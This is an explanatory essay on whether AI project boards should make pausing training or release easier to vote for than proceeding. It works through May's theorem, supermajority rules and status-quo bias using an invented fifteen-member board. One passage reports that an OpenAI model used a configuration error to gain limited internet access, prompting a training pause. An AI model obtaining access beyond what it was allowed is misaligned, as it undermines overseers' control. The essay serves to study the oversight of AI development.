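# The neutrality objection to making AI pauses easier to vote for than AI deployments

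## The voting rule and the objection to it

A voting rule sets how many votes an option needs before a group adopts it. Most committees and legislatures use simple majority, where the option with more votes wins, and many require more votes for decisions they consider dangerous or hard to undo. Some writers on advanced AI want AI projects to go further by letting a few people pause the work and requiring a large majority to start it again. The neutrality objection is that such a rule favours one side before anyone has voted, because it makes pausing easier to vote for than proceeding.

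The term "neutrality" comes from voting theory. A voting rule is neutral if the outcome switches whenever every voter switches sides, so the rule favors neither option because of its label. Neutrality is one of the conditions in the mathematician Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about simple majority rule.

### A board of fifteen

An invented example with numbers makes the arguments easier to check. Suppose a joint AI project has a board of 15 members, who all vote on every question and have one vote each. Proceeding takes 11 votes and pausing takes 5. "Proceed" covers starting, continuing or resuming training (the long computation that produces a model) and releasing a finished model. "Pause" covers halting training and withholding release. The closest published proposal is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which describes a government-run project in which any member of staff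 could halt a training run and the board might need a large majority to resume it.

An option's threshold is the number of votes it needs. Under simple majority, both options have the same threshold, which is 8 for 15 voters. The example board instead requires 11 votes to proceed, a supermajority (more than a simple majority), and 5 to pause, a submajority (fewer than half the voters). These are the same rule described in two ways. If 11 or more members vote to proceed, at most 4 remain to vote for a pause. If 10 or fewer vote to proceed, at least 5 vote to pause, and the pause is adopted. Defending "11 to proceed" therefore means defending "5 to pause", even if the second sounds harder to justify.

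The arithmetic works only because everyone votes. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, points out that "a majority" means little until one knows whether it is a majority of the votes cast or of the whole membership. The example board counts against the whole membership. Under that rule, an abstention hurts a motion as much as a vote against it, because the motion needs the same number of votes from fewer people. If three members stayed at home and the rest split 10 to 2 for proceeding, neither side would reach its threshold, and whatever was in force before the meeting would stay in force.

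Supermajority rules are common. It takes two thirds of the United States Congress to override a president's veto, and ten of twelve jurors to convict in England. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by the research group Forethought, describes stricter voting rules as protecting members who would otherwise lose, but also slowing the organisation's decisions.

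Submajority rules that settle a matter are harder to find. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) lists examples that include the one fifth of legislators present who can force a roll-call vote in either house of Congress, and the four Supreme Court justices who can put a case on the Court's agenda. In both, the minority gets a recorded vote or a hearing, and the majority still decides the matter. On the AI board, five members can obtain the pause itself. The usual worry about submajority decisions, that a later majority will simply reverse them, does not apply here because proceeding takes 11 votes. Ten members who dislike the pause can call another vote, but they will lose again.

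Any five members can thus veto proceeding, and the rule gives no veto to a named person or country. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) defines a veto by group size. A group can veto an option if it is large enough to keep that option from winning by voting against it, however everyone else votes. On a board of 15 under simple majority, the smallest group with a veto has 8 members, whichever option it wants to stop. On the example board, it takes 5 members to stop the project from proceeding and 11 to stop a pause.

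### Pausing training and withholding release

The status quo is whatever is in force when the board votes, and it stays in force if no motion passes. Supermajority rules normally protect it. Goodin and List describe rules under which one option, typically the status quo, is the default and prevails unless a rival wins the required majority. They say such rules have "a powerful conservative bias". The AI board's rule fits that description when the board votes on releasing a model, but not when it votes on training that is already running.

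Training is usually under way when somebody on the project becomes worried about a model, and a finished model usually stays unreleased until someone decides to release it. Pausing and releasing therefore both usually change the status quo, but a pause needs 5 votes and a release needs 11.

OpenAI faced decisions about both pausing and deploying AI in September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI separately decided not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety requirements. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, spoke of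 "an extremely high bar" for models that go out to users. OpenAI had to interrupt ongoing work to pause training, but it only had to keep Astra unreleased.

On the example board the votes fall out as follows.

| Question before the board | In force before the vote | Votes that change it | Votes that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is running | Proceed | 5, to pause | 11, to continue |
| Training has stopped | Pause | 11, to resume | 5, to stay paused |
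| A finished model is unreleased | Pause | 11, to release | 5, to withhold |

The threshold depends on whether a decision restrains or permits an activity, and restraint needs fewer votes in every row. When training is already running, members who want it to continue need 11 votes, whereas an ordinary supermajority rule would require the supermajority from those who want to stop it.

Some people lose when a model stays unreleased, even if the board has not yet done anything. As Goodin and List write, "Leaving matters unsettled is itself a decision". Their example is Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary election, in which a candidate needed the support of more than half of all registered voters. Turnout was low and many constituencies elected no one. The empty seats in effect served the Communist Party and the old party elite. Withholding a model likewise leaves some people better off than release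 would and others worse off, and those who are worse off can fairly ask how the decision came about.

### Ten members lose to five

Suppose the board votes on releasing a model, and the count is 10 to 5 in favor. The model stays unreleased, even though all fifteen members have read the same test results and heard the same discussion. If every vote were reversed, so that ten members wanted to withhold the model and five wanted to release it, the model would still stay unreleased. Five members therefore get their way when they oppose release but not when they favor it, and the two cases differ only in what the members want.

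The count is the same whether the five gave excellent reasons, poor ones or none. A defender could reply that a few worried experts are sometimes right when the majority is wrong. They surely are, but experts with good reasons can use them to try to persuade their colleagues. Under simple majority, the five would have to persuade three of the ten. Under the board's rule, they don't have to persuade anyone, while the ten must persuade one of the five.

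Withholding the model won with 5 votes. If the board had also required 11 votes to withhold it, that option would have fallen further short than release did. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1965 that, under supermajority rules, the status quo could not get the required majority either, and Goodin and List take up his objection.

The objection is that one side had an advantage before the tests and the discussion took place, and that neither could remove it. An objector can hold this view without thinking that majorities are wise or that the model in question is safe.

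The defender's first answer is that if wrongly proceeding would do more harm than wrongly pausing, the board should require more support to proceed than to pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that enforce limits on their own use, tentatively makes a similar argument for a much stronger veto, one that any single approving party could use. It suggests that such a veto might be desirable because AI development could have global and even existential effects, and the veto would make it require the consent of all major stakeholders. The paper also expects that major states would refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

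The defender of the AI board compares its voting rule to the one used in criminal trials. Most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and they accept a rule that lets three of twelve English jurors prevent a conviction. The defender argues that the board's rule should likewise guard against the worse of two mistakes.

### Unequal, unjustified, entrenching

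The neutrality objection can mean three different things, and the defender's reply about unequal harm answers only one of them.

The most modest claim is that the rule is unequal, and checking it requires no knowledge of AI. The reversed vote shows that the rule treats the two options unequally, since a neutral rule would have given the opposite result the second time. Whether it also treats the members unequally is less clear. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, a defence of such rules, argues that they treat every voter identically and only the outcomes differently. That is true of the board, where two members could swap ballots without changing any result. Theorists call this anonymity, meaning that only the number of votes counts, not who cast them. But the political scientist Neal Riemer argued in 1951, in a passage that Goodin and List quote, that under special-majority rules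 the views of the minority's members are "more heavily weighted" than those of the majority's. On the board, a member who wants a pause needs four allies, while a member who wants to proceed needs ten. Both descriptions are accurate, but Riemer's has more force once the members know which side they are on, because the difference in allies then disadvantages identifiable people.

Calling the rule unjustified, and not only unequal, means claiming that no good reason supports the inequality. The harm from wrongly proceeding is relevant to this claim because it is offered as such a reason. Goodin and List put the burden of proof on whoever wants the options treated differently. They think defenders of criminal juries can meet that burden, but they see no reason to favor either party at the outset of a civil trial, which is decided on the balance of probabilities. An unequal rule can therefore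 be justified, so showing that the board's rule is unequal is not enough to show that anything is wrong with it.

According to Goodin and List, a justification has to cover the strength of the bias as well as its existence. An argument that pauses should be easier to adopt than under simple majority might support a threshold of 7 or 6 votes, but a threshold of 5 needs a further premise about how much worse one mistake is than the other. What the veto protects also matters. The *Journal of Democracy* essay *When Should the Majority Rule?* observes that supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. The ten members have less to complain of if the other five are defending someone's right not to be put in danger than if the five simply want a slower project.

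The claim that the rule entrenches one side is a prediction about who will keep winning, and it depends on who sits on the board. Suppose one government appoints five members who will all vote to pause whatever the tests show. They form a fixed bloc, a group whose votes on an issue are known in advance and do not change. No motion to proceed can pass, however the other ten members vote. A fixed bloc of five in favor of proceeding would have much less power, because it would still need six of the other ten votes, and any five of those ten members could stop it. Under simple majority, a bloc of five needs three more votes whichever option it wants.

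If the members do change their minds as evidence comes in, no group can count on the result, even though the rule is just as unequal. The five who vote to pause in March may not be the five who vote to pause in June, and a motion that failed in March may pass later. An objector could therefore be right that the rule is unjustified but wrong that it entrenches anyone. Conversely, thresholds that made good sense for an open-minded board can give five people lasting control once appointments follow a party line. The thresholds are the same in either case, so telling which kind of board this is would require the list of who appointed whom and the record of past votes.

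## May's theorem and what it says about favouring one option

*A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May 1952) proves that simple majority is the only voting rule for choosing between two options that meets four modest-looking conditions, one of which is neutrality. Political theorists have relied on the result ever since. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List 2004) lists many of them, including Robert Dahl, who made it the second of his four justifications for majority rule.

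An objector to the AI board's rule can therefore appeal to a proof. Because the board does not use simple majority, its rule breaks at least one of the four conditions. The proof does not establish whether that is a fault.

### The four conditions

A vote to proceed is written as 1, a vote to pause as −1 and an abstention as 0. The votes of all n voters form a list v = (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ). A voting rule is a function f that turns each list into a decision. The group proceeds if f(v) = 1 and pauses if f(v) = −1, and the two options tie if f(v) = 0. The table follows the formulation in Hansen's (2009) slides, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, which have the same title as May's paper.

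| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A decision for every set of votes | However people vote, the rule gives exactly one result | f(v) has exactly one value for every v |
| Anonymity | Only the number of votes counts, not who cast them | f(v) = f(w) whenever w lists the votes of v in another order |
| Neutrality | If every voter switches sides, the outcome switches too | f(−v) = −f(v) |
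| Positive responsiveness | Added support never hurts an option, and one changed vote breaks a tie | If f(v) is 0 or 1, and w differs from v only because one voter moved towards 1, then f(w) = 1 |

A tie counts as a result, so a rule can give a result for every set of votes without always choosing an option. The condition excludes rules such as Hansen's example, which adopts both options when the votes are equal. In *Formalizing May's Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the proof, Li (2022) notes that many later authors drop this condition because a mathematical function gives exactly one value anyway.

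The formal condition for positive responsiveness covers only shifts in votes towards proceeding. If a neutral rule meets it, the rule also responds positively to shifts towards pausing, but one has to check both directions when a rule may not be neutral.

### The proof

Anonymity means that it makes no difference who casts which vote, so the outcome can depend only on how many people vote to proceed, how many vote to pause and how many abstain.

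Now suppose that seven members of the board vote to proceed, seven vote to pause and one abstains, and that the result is to proceed. If everyone switched sides, neutrality would require a pause. But the count would still be seven, seven and one, so anonymity would require the same result as before, which is a contradiction. Assuming a pause at the start leads to the same contradiction, so equal support must give a tie. In symbols, f(v) = f(−v) = −f(v), so f(v) must be zero, the only number equal to its own negative.

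If the member who abstained now votes to proceed, the count is 8 to 7, and positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of proceeding. If an opponent then switches sides, the count is 9 to 6 and proceeding still wins, because added support cannot make a winning option lose. The same reasoning applies at 10 to 5 and at every count up to 15 to 0. Hansen generalises this by induction on the size of the lead. A lead of m votes for proceeding is one vote away from a lead of m − 1, and a lead of zero is a tie, so proceeding wins whenever it has more votes.

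Neutrality then implies that pausing also wins whenever it leads, because any such count is the reverse of one in which proceeding leads. The resulting rule is simple majority, which meets all four conditions.

The example board needs a small adjustment, because 15 people who all vote can never split equally. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, sketch a proof that also covers this case. Suppose an 8–7 vote to proceed led to a pause. Neutrality and anonymity would then require every 7–8 vote to lead to proceeding. Now suppose one of the eight switches to pausing. Pausing was already winning and has gained a vote, so it must still win, but the count is now 7–8, which requires proceeding to win. Because of this contradiction, 8 votes must be enough to proceed and, by neutrality, enough to pause.

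### Where the board's rule fails

On the example board, f(v) = 1 if at least 11 members vote to proceed, and f(v) = −1 otherwise. The 10–5 vote and its reverse both give −1, but neutrality requires them to give opposite results.

The other conditions hold as long as everyone votes. The rule is anonymous, as the previous section noted. Gaining votes never makes a winning option lose, and there are no ties to break. Every possible set of 15 votes produces one result.

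The board's rule therefore violates only one of May's conditions, neutrality. Hansen gives an example of a rule that breaks each condition while keeping the other three. His example for neutrality is a two-thirds requirement for one of the options, which is similar to the board's rule. Neutrality thus doesn't follow from the other three conditions, and a defender of the board can consistently reject it while accepting that votes should count equally and that support for an option should help it.

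Abstentions complicate this result. If the deadlock at 10–2, with three members absent, counts as a tie, the rule also violates positive responsiveness, because one more vote to pause would not break the tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that rules requiring 11 votes for either option have the same defect, even though they are neutral.

May's theorem doesn't measure how badly a rule breaks neutrality. A board that needed 9 votes to proceed and 7 to pause would break it just as the example board does, since an 8–7 vote and its reverse would both lead to a pause. Yet most people would find 9 and 7 easier to accept than 11 and 5. Explaining why requires a version of neutrality that comes in degrees.

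### Neutral at eleven votes, but not at ten

Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules*, supplies such a version. He fixes a number of votes q and calls a rule q-neutral if switching every vote switches the outcome exactly when one side has at least q supporters. When neither side has that many, the same option must win before and after the switch. He then proves that if q is more than half the voters, the anonymous, responsive and q-neutral rules are precisely those under which one option wins if and only if it has at least q supporters. (Responsiveness here means only that a winning option stays the winner when it gains a supporter, because his rules never produce ties.)

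With q = 11 and 15 voters, the possible counts divide as follows.

| Votes to proceed – votes to pause | Outcome | Outcome if every vote switches | Are the options treated evenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–0 to 11–4 | Proceed | Pause | Yes |
| 10–5, 9–6, 8–7 | Pause | Pause | No |
| 7–8, 6–9, 5–10 | Pause | Pause | No |
| 4–11 to 0–15 | Pause | Proceed | Yes |

There are 16 possible counts, from 0 to 15 votes to proceed, and the board treats six of them unevenly. A threshold of 9 to proceed would leave two uneven counts, 8–7 and 7–8, while requiring unanimity would leave 14. The objector can use these numbers to say that one non-neutral rule is further from neutrality than another, which May's theorem provides no way to do.

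The proof also shows why one option wins all the middle counts. The same option must win at 10–5 and 5–10, because neither side has 11 votes. If that option is pausing, it wins at 10–5 with only five supporters, so it must keep winning as it gains supporters at 9–6, 8–7 and so on through 5–10. If it is proceeding, it wins at 5–10 and, for the same reason, at every count up to 10–5. So exactly two rules fit the conditions, the example board's rule and one that needs 11 votes to pause but lets 5 members proceed.

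Hermida-Rivera's conditions do not distinguish between these two boards, because they measure the size of a bias and let whoever writes the rule choose its direction. Anyone who defends making pauses the easier option therefore needs a separate reason for favouring pauses.

Hermida-Rivera gives a reason for treating close votes differently from lopsided ones. He suggests that when many legislators support one option, they are arguably certain which option is best, and they would be just as certain if they all held the opposite view. When the vote is close, they are arguably unsure and should probably keep the status quo to avoid a risky and costly reform. He is right to hedge, because a vote count measures agreement rather than certainty. Ten members who are each nearly sure that a model is safe would count as less certain than eleven who barely lean that way. His reasoning also supports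 only half of what the board does. It justifies withholding a model after a 10–5 vote to release it, but not halting a training run after a 10–5 vote to continue.

He also proves that no anonymous and responsive rule is q-neutral when q is half the voters or fewer. Suppose q = 5 and, of 15 members, five favour each option and five are indifferent. Since each option has five supporters, q-neutrality requires the outcome to switch if the two sides swap votes. But the swap leaves the counts unchanged, so anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same. This does not rule out letting five members pause the project, because when everyone votes, "5 to pause" is the same rule as "11 to proceed", which fits the conditions with q = 11.

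### Elections and constitutional amendments

May's theorem shows that if a group wants a rule with these four properties, it must use simple majority. If the group does not want one of the properties, the theorem shows only what it gives up by using another rule. The objector therefore needs the further premise that a board deciding on AI training must treat its two options equally.

That premise is easy to defend in elections. In the working paper *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin (1998) call neutrality a natural requirement of representative democracy because it "prohibits procedural discrimination against candidates". They write that rules without it build in preconceived rankings, for instance in favour of the status quo. In the published article of the same title, Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) say that neutrality is hard to quarrel with in political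 elections, but that one might want to give "no change" special treatment when a nation considers amending its constitution, so that amendments pass only with overwhelming support.

A plausible reason for the difference is that candidates, and the voters who want them as representatives, can complain of being treated unfairly. People who object to the requirements for passing a proposed amendment do so on behalf of those who would benefit from the change, not on behalf of the amendment itself.

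A release decision looks more like an amendment in this respect. Neither releasing nor withholding a model is a candidate for office, and what matters is how the decision affects people inside and outside the project. So the board's designers may consider an unequal rule without wronging anyone by doing so. The comparison does not fully justify the example board, because Dasgupta and Maskin's exception allows a rule to favour only "no change".

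Goodin and List similarly defend May's conditions for "regular electoral decisions", in which nothing justifies treating voters or options differently, but accept that some conditions may need relaxing elsewhere. Their examples are expert panels, where some voters may deserve more weight, and juries and certain referendums, where one option may deserve an advantage. An AI board that judges test results partly resembles both an expert panel and a jury. Those who want the board's rules to favour one option still have to show that the resemblance is close enough to justify that particular advantage.

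### Rappaport's reply

The legal scholar Michael Rappaport, writing at Law & Liberty, accepts the theorem but denies that it counts against supermajority rules. He argues that a failure of neutrality shows only that the rule favours one decision compared with simple majority, and that someone must justify favouring it. He finds this demand reasonable and thinks he can meet it.

His main example is a rule that requires three fifths of a legislature to pass new spending. He and the legal scholar John McGinnis have argued that special interests push disproportionately for spending laws, and that the higher threshold offsets their influence. They defend supermajorities for constitutional provisions on the different ground that these provisions constrain governments for a long time and are hard to repeal. Such provisions therefore need to be better than ordinary laws, and a demanding procedure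 helps keep out bad ones.

The spending argument would also apply to an AI board if some members wanted to proceed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suppose that six of the 15 form a fixed bloc in favour of proceeding, perhaps because their employers profit from releases. Under simple majority, the bloc needs only two of the other nine votes. With a threshold of 11, it needs five of the nine, which is a simple majority of the members who are weighing the evidence. The rule is then neutral among those nine, and the unequal threshold has removed the bias that the bloc would otherwise have introduced.

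This defence depends on facts about the members. If no one has committed in advance to proceeding, the threshold of 11 has no influence to correct for and introduces a bias. If the fixed bloc wants to pause, the same reasoning supports a lower threshold for proceeding. A board that invoked Rappaport's argument should therefore give its critics evidence about who stands to gain from a release.

Rappaport also compares supermajority rules with the habits of someone who tends to overeat. Such a person might sensibly make it harder for herself to decide to eat than to decide not to. The comparison helps to show that good decision-making does not always require treating options neutrally. It is less convincing as a model for a board, because the dieter restrains only herself, whereas five board members impose a pause on ten others who may see no weakness in themselves that needs correcting. If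 all 15 had agreed to the rule before they knew which side they would take, the ten would have less reason to complain.

Rappaport's more basic claim is that democracy itself must be justified by its results, and that a "contestable and abstract notion of equality" is not reason enough to use an inferior system. Someone who thinks that members are entitled to equal influence whichever way they vote will reply that the results are contestable too, since the members of an AI board disagree about whether it is better to release the model. Rappaport's position is strongest when members can agree in advance about a danger, such as some of them having money at stake, without first agreeing about the particular model.

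### When states have different numbers of votes

An international AI project might give some governments more votes than others. Suppose five states hold 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the 15 votes, and each state casts all its votes the same way. Proceeding still takes 11 votes, and pausing takes 5.

If the largest state wants to pause and the other four want to proceed, the vote is 10–5 for proceeding, but the project pauses. If the largest and smallest states swap positions, the vote becomes 14–1 and the project proceeds, even though four states still want to proceed and one still wants to pause. Anonymity fails because the outcome depends on which states cast the votes. Neutrality fails too, because if every state switched sides in the 10–5 vote, the project would still pause. Weighting also lets one government impose a pause alone, whereas the original board needed five members to agree.

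Weights and unequal thresholds are separate departures from May's conditions. If the same five states decided by a simple majority of the 15 votes, reversing every vote would reverse the outcome, so the rule would be neutral, but it would still favour the larger states. An objector who wants both equal states and equal options therefore has to argue for each separately, and a defender has to justify each departure separately. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) treat anonymity much as they treat neutrality. They note that many people want to abolish the Electoral College in US presidential elections because it gives voters in different states unequal power, but they allow that it might be proper to give citizens with low incomes more weight in a choice between national health plans.

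A voting rule can fail anonymity without giving some members more power than others. May remarked that "equality" was a more usual name for the condition, but *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2020) questions whether anonymity and equality are the same. In its example, nine voters live in three counties, with voters 1 to 3 in the first, 4 to 6 in the second and 7 to 9 in the third. Each county chooses a representative by simple majority, and the three representatives then decide the same way. If voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, A carries two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange ballots, B carries two counties and wins. The rule therefore fails anonymity, but no voter has a better position than any other, because one could relabel the voters and counties to put any person in any other's place without changing how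 the rule works.

The same arrangement for the AI board would have five states with three members each. If three states voted two to one to proceed and the other two voted unanimously against, six members would defeat nine. But six suitably placed members could also impose a pause, since reversing all the votes would always reverse the outcome. A minority can therefore win under a neutral rule. The neutrality objection applies only when a minority can win in just one direction, so someone who thinks minorities should never win needs a different objection.

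### A restricted release as a third option

May's theorem covers only two options, and a project with a finished model often has more. It might release the model to the public, release it to a small group of approved users, or withhold it. May thought one could build the group's choice from its decisions about each pair. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's reply that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that if the group prefers the first option to the second and the second to the third, it also prefers the first to the third.

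Group preferences can fail to be transitive even when every member's are. Suppose that five members rank public release first, restricted release second and withholding last. Five others rank restricted release first, withholding second and public release last. The remaining five rank withholding first, public release second and restricted release last, perhaps because they think giving a powerful model to a privileged few is the worst option. Public release then beats restricted release, restricted release beats withholding, and withholding beats public release, each by 10 to 5. Every option loses to another, so simple majority gives no winner. The cycle arises because the last group ranks restricted release, the middle course, last. If everyone ranked it first or second, no such cycle could arise.

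Even without a cycle, neutrality no longer identifies a single rule. Goodin and List prove that if each member casts a single vote, the extended versions of May's conditions lead to plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, whether or not it has a majority. If six members favour public release, five favour withholding and four favour restricted release, plurality rule selects public release with six of the 15 votes.

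If the members rank all three options, many rules satisfy May's conditions. Holliday and Pacuit add further conditions, chiefly that an extra voter who ranks an option first should never make it lose, and that an option that would otherwise win should still win when a losing option is added, if it beats the added option one to one. These conditions lead to Minimax, which chooses the option whose worst one-to-one defeat is smallest. In the example, suppose that the supporters of public release and of withholding all rank restricted release second. Restricted release then beats public release by 9 to 6 and withholding by 10 to 5, so Minimax chooses it.

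The example board's result could also depend on how it classifies restricted release. If it counts both kinds of release as proceeding and first asks whether to release the model in any form, ten members say yes, one short of the threshold of 11, and the model stays unreleased. If it counts restricted release as a way of withholding the model from the public, that option no longer needs 11 votes. Unlike a neutral rule, a rule that favours pausing requires the options to be sorted in this way, so whoever decides how to classify restricted release can settle the outcome before the members vote.

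## Favouring the status quo and favouring a pause are different things

A project can guard against rash decisions with either of two rules. One makes pausing easier than proceeding, whatever the project is doing, and the other makes any change of course hard. The rules have different effects once training is running. Five worried members can stop the run under a rule that favours pausing, but even ten may fail to stop it under a rule that favours the status quo.

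A voting rule has direction bias if it makes one particular option, such as a pause, easier to adopt than the other, regardless of which is in force. It has status-quo bias if it makes whichever option is in force easier to keep than to replace. The neutrality objection is about direction bias, whereas most familiar supermajority rules have status-quo bias.

### Adding up the thresholds

The following arithmetic is this reference's own. Let g be the number of votes needed to proceed, h the number needed to pause and n the number of members, all of whom vote. If x members vote to proceed, then n − x vote to pause. A motion to proceed passes when x ≥ g, and a motion to pause passes when n − x ≥ h, or equivalently when x ≤ n − h.

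- If g + h = n + 1, then n − h = g − 1. Every x is either at least g or at most g − 1, so exactly one of the two motions can pass, and the outcome never depends on what is in force.
- If g + h is larger than n + 1, neither motion can pass when x lies strictly between n − h and g. There are g + h − n − 1 such counts, and each leaves the status quo in place.
- If g + h is smaller than n + 1, both motions can pass when x is at least g and at most n − h. There are n + 1 − g − h such counts.

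The sum of the two thresholds therefore determines whether the policy already in force affects the outcome. On a board of 15, it has no effect when the sum is 16. The difference between the thresholds determines whether the rule favours pausing or deployment.

| Votes to proceed | Votes to pause | Sum | Easier to pause than to proceed? | Counts with no single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 16 | No | None |
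| 11 | 5 | 16 | Yes | None |
| 11 | 11 | 22 | No | 10–5 to 5–10: neither motion passes |
| 12 | 5 | 17 | Yes | 11–4: neither motion passes |
| 9 | 5 | 14 | Yes | 10–5 and 9–6: both motions pass |

The example board needs 11 votes to proceed and 5 to pause, so it favours a pause but not the status quo. If 10 members vote to proceed and 5 vote to pause, the result is a pause whether or not training was already running.

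Requiring 11 votes both to halt a project and to restart one favours only the status quo. The same 10–5 vote now leaves a running project running and a stopped one stopped. The reverse vote does too, so ten members who want to halt training cannot do it. A large majority requirement "for all major decisions", proposed in the name of caution, therefore protects a training run as firmly as it protects a pause.

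Thresholds of 12 votes to proceed and 5 to pause favour both the status quo and a pause, although they look like a slightly more careful version of the example board. After an 11–4 vote for proceeding, a running project continues because four members cannot pause it, and a stopped project stays stopped because eleven cannot restart it. To require 12 votes for proceeding without favouring the status quo, a board would have to let four members pause a project.

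If resuming takes 9 votes and pausing takes 5, a board split 10–5 in favour of resuming can pass both motions. The five can vote to pause, the ten can then vote to resume, and the project's course depends on who is allowed the last motion. Drafters could easily write this rule by accident if they settled the two thresholds in separate discussions. "A third of the board may halt training" and "three fifths may start it" both sound reasonable, and on a board of 15 they give thresholds of 5 and 9.

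Only the first row of the table avoids both biases and conflicting results. If g = h and g + h = n + 1, both thresholds equal (n + 1)/2, which is simple majority. Counting therefore gives May's result again.

A second kind of reversal separates the two biases more sharply than May's neutrality condition, which does not mention a status quo. Suppose every member switches sides and the project's starting position is also reversed. With thresholds of 11 and 11, a running project that continues after a 10–5 vote becomes a stopped project that stays stopped after a 5–10 vote, so the outcome switches too. On the example board, the project pauses both times. An objector can still complain that two thresholds of 11 favour people who like things as they are, but not that they favour pausing or running the project as such.

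In an appendix, Goodin and List prove that a voting rule must consist of two cut-offs if it gives one result for every set of votes, counts all votes equally and never lets added support hurt an option. They measure the cut-offs by the size of the lead. The example board fits this form, since it proceeds if proceeding leads by at least 7 votes and pauses if proceeding leads by 5 or fewer. A lead of 6 is impossible when 15 people vote. Their rules can leave a gap between the cut-offs but never an overlap, so the board with thresholds of 9 and 5 falls outside their theory.

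### Protecting whatever exists, or protecting a pause

Supermajority rules usually protect the status quo, but they could protect another option instead. In *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski imagines rules under which a privileged option wins if a large enough minority supports it, whether or not it is the status quo. His hypothetical examples are rules that would extend intellectual property rights, or restrict abortion, unless two thirds of the voters objected. He says he knows of no actual rule like this.

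On a board of 15, a two-thirds rule for pauses would require ten votes to proceed and six to pause. The example board uses the same sort of rule with a slightly stronger bias toward pausing, so Przeworski could find no precedent for what its defenders propose.

When Congress fails to override a president's veto, or a proposed constitutional amendment falls short, existing law stays the same. Those cases are good precedents for requiring 11 votes to release a model that nobody outside the project has yet used, but poor ones for letting five members halt a run that ten want to continue, because there the minority changes the status quo.

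The lack of precedent is weak evidence against the rule. Przeworski was reporting what he happened to know in a short note about legislatures, and he did not survey boards or safety committees. A defender could also say that laws stay the same until somebody amends them, while a training run keeps changing the model, so leaving a run alone may be a larger step than leaving a law alone. That is a reason to doubt that the status quo deserves protection during training, but showing that a pause deserves protection takes a further argument.

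Przeworski is mainly criticising the protection that existing arrangements get from institutions that look majoritarian. His main example is a legislature with two chambers. Suppose the AI board sat as panels of nine and six, and every motion needed a simple majority in each. A motion could pass with nine votes if five came from the larger panel and four from the smaller. It could also fail with twelve, if all nine members of the larger panel supported it but only three of the smaller did. The same would be true of motions to pause and motions to proceed, so the board would be biased towards the status quo even though each panel decided by simple majority.

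The effect grows quickly when supporters are unevenly spread. The US House has about 81 percent of the seats in Congress. By Przeworski's formula, if 86 percent of a bill's supporters sat in the House, the bill would need support from roughly two thirds of all members to pass both chambers. He found that at the end of the twentieth century, about 80 percent of representative institutions had either a divided legislature or an outside actor, other than the courts, that could block or delay laws.

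He objects that such devices protect whatever the status quo is in every field, and he is sympathetic to explicit rules about which criteria a group should use to decide which issues. His sympathy for explicit rules helps the defender of the AI board a little, because a charter with the rule "five members may pause training" makes clear whom it favours, and critics can demand reasons. A two-panel board could make pausing just as hard as resuming without anyone having to defend either hurdle. But an open bias still needs a justification, and although Przeworski allows that rights, expert knowledge or caution can be grounds for giving up neutrality, he treats these as exceptions.

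### Why a minority veto has a price

Goodin and List show that the choice between the two biases is hard to escape. They prove that a voting rule can have any two of three properties a group might want, but not all three. The first is that a minority can veto decisions. The second is symmetry, their name for neutrality. The third is the absence of "non-trivial ties", meaning that a vote never ends without a result when one side has more votes than the other.

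Suppose that in the 10–5 vote any five members can veto proceeding and, by symmetry, any five can veto pausing. The five who voted to pause block proceeding, and the ten who voted to proceed are more than enough to block a pause. Neither option wins, although one has twice as many supporters. The only choices are to remove the veto, allow it against only one option, or accept the deadlock.

Simple majority removes the veto but keeps symmetry and a clear result. The example board uses what Goodin and List call an asymmetrical special majority, which keeps the veto and a clear result but gives up symmetry. Thresholds of 11 and 11, a symmetrical special majority, keep the veto and symmetry but allow deadlocks. Thresholds of 12 and 5 are worse than any of these because they are asymmetrical and still allow a deadlock at 11–4.

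If a group rules out deadlocks, making one option easier to veto makes the other harder to veto. Goodin and List prove that the numbers of members needed to veto each option must add up to at least the number of voters. On the example board, those numbers are 5 and 11, which add up to 16. If three members could stop the project, it would take 13 to stop a pause.

The trilemma leaves anyone choosing a rule with two questions. The first is whether there is a reason to give a veto to a group smaller than a majority. If there is, the second is whether there is also a reason for a stronger presumption in favour of one option. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second arrives at the symmetrical rule.

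Some arguments for the AI board miss this distinction. Suppose a defender says that a few member states have distinctive interests that the majority might override. That is a reason for a veto, and Goodin and List accept such reasons. But the same states could lose just as much from a pause, for instance if they had paid for the computers and expected the model to run their hospitals. Protecting minorities in general supports thresholds of 11 and 11. To justify 11 and 5, the defender must also argue that minorities who want to pause need more protection than minorities who want to proceed.

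### What to do with a deadlock

Goodin and List think the symmetrical rule deserves more use than it gets. They prove that if a rule meets all of May's conditions except that one changed vote need not break a tie, it must be a symmetrical special majority of some size, with simple majority at one extreme and unanimity near the other. (Beyond unanimity lies a rule that demands an impossible lead and always ties.)

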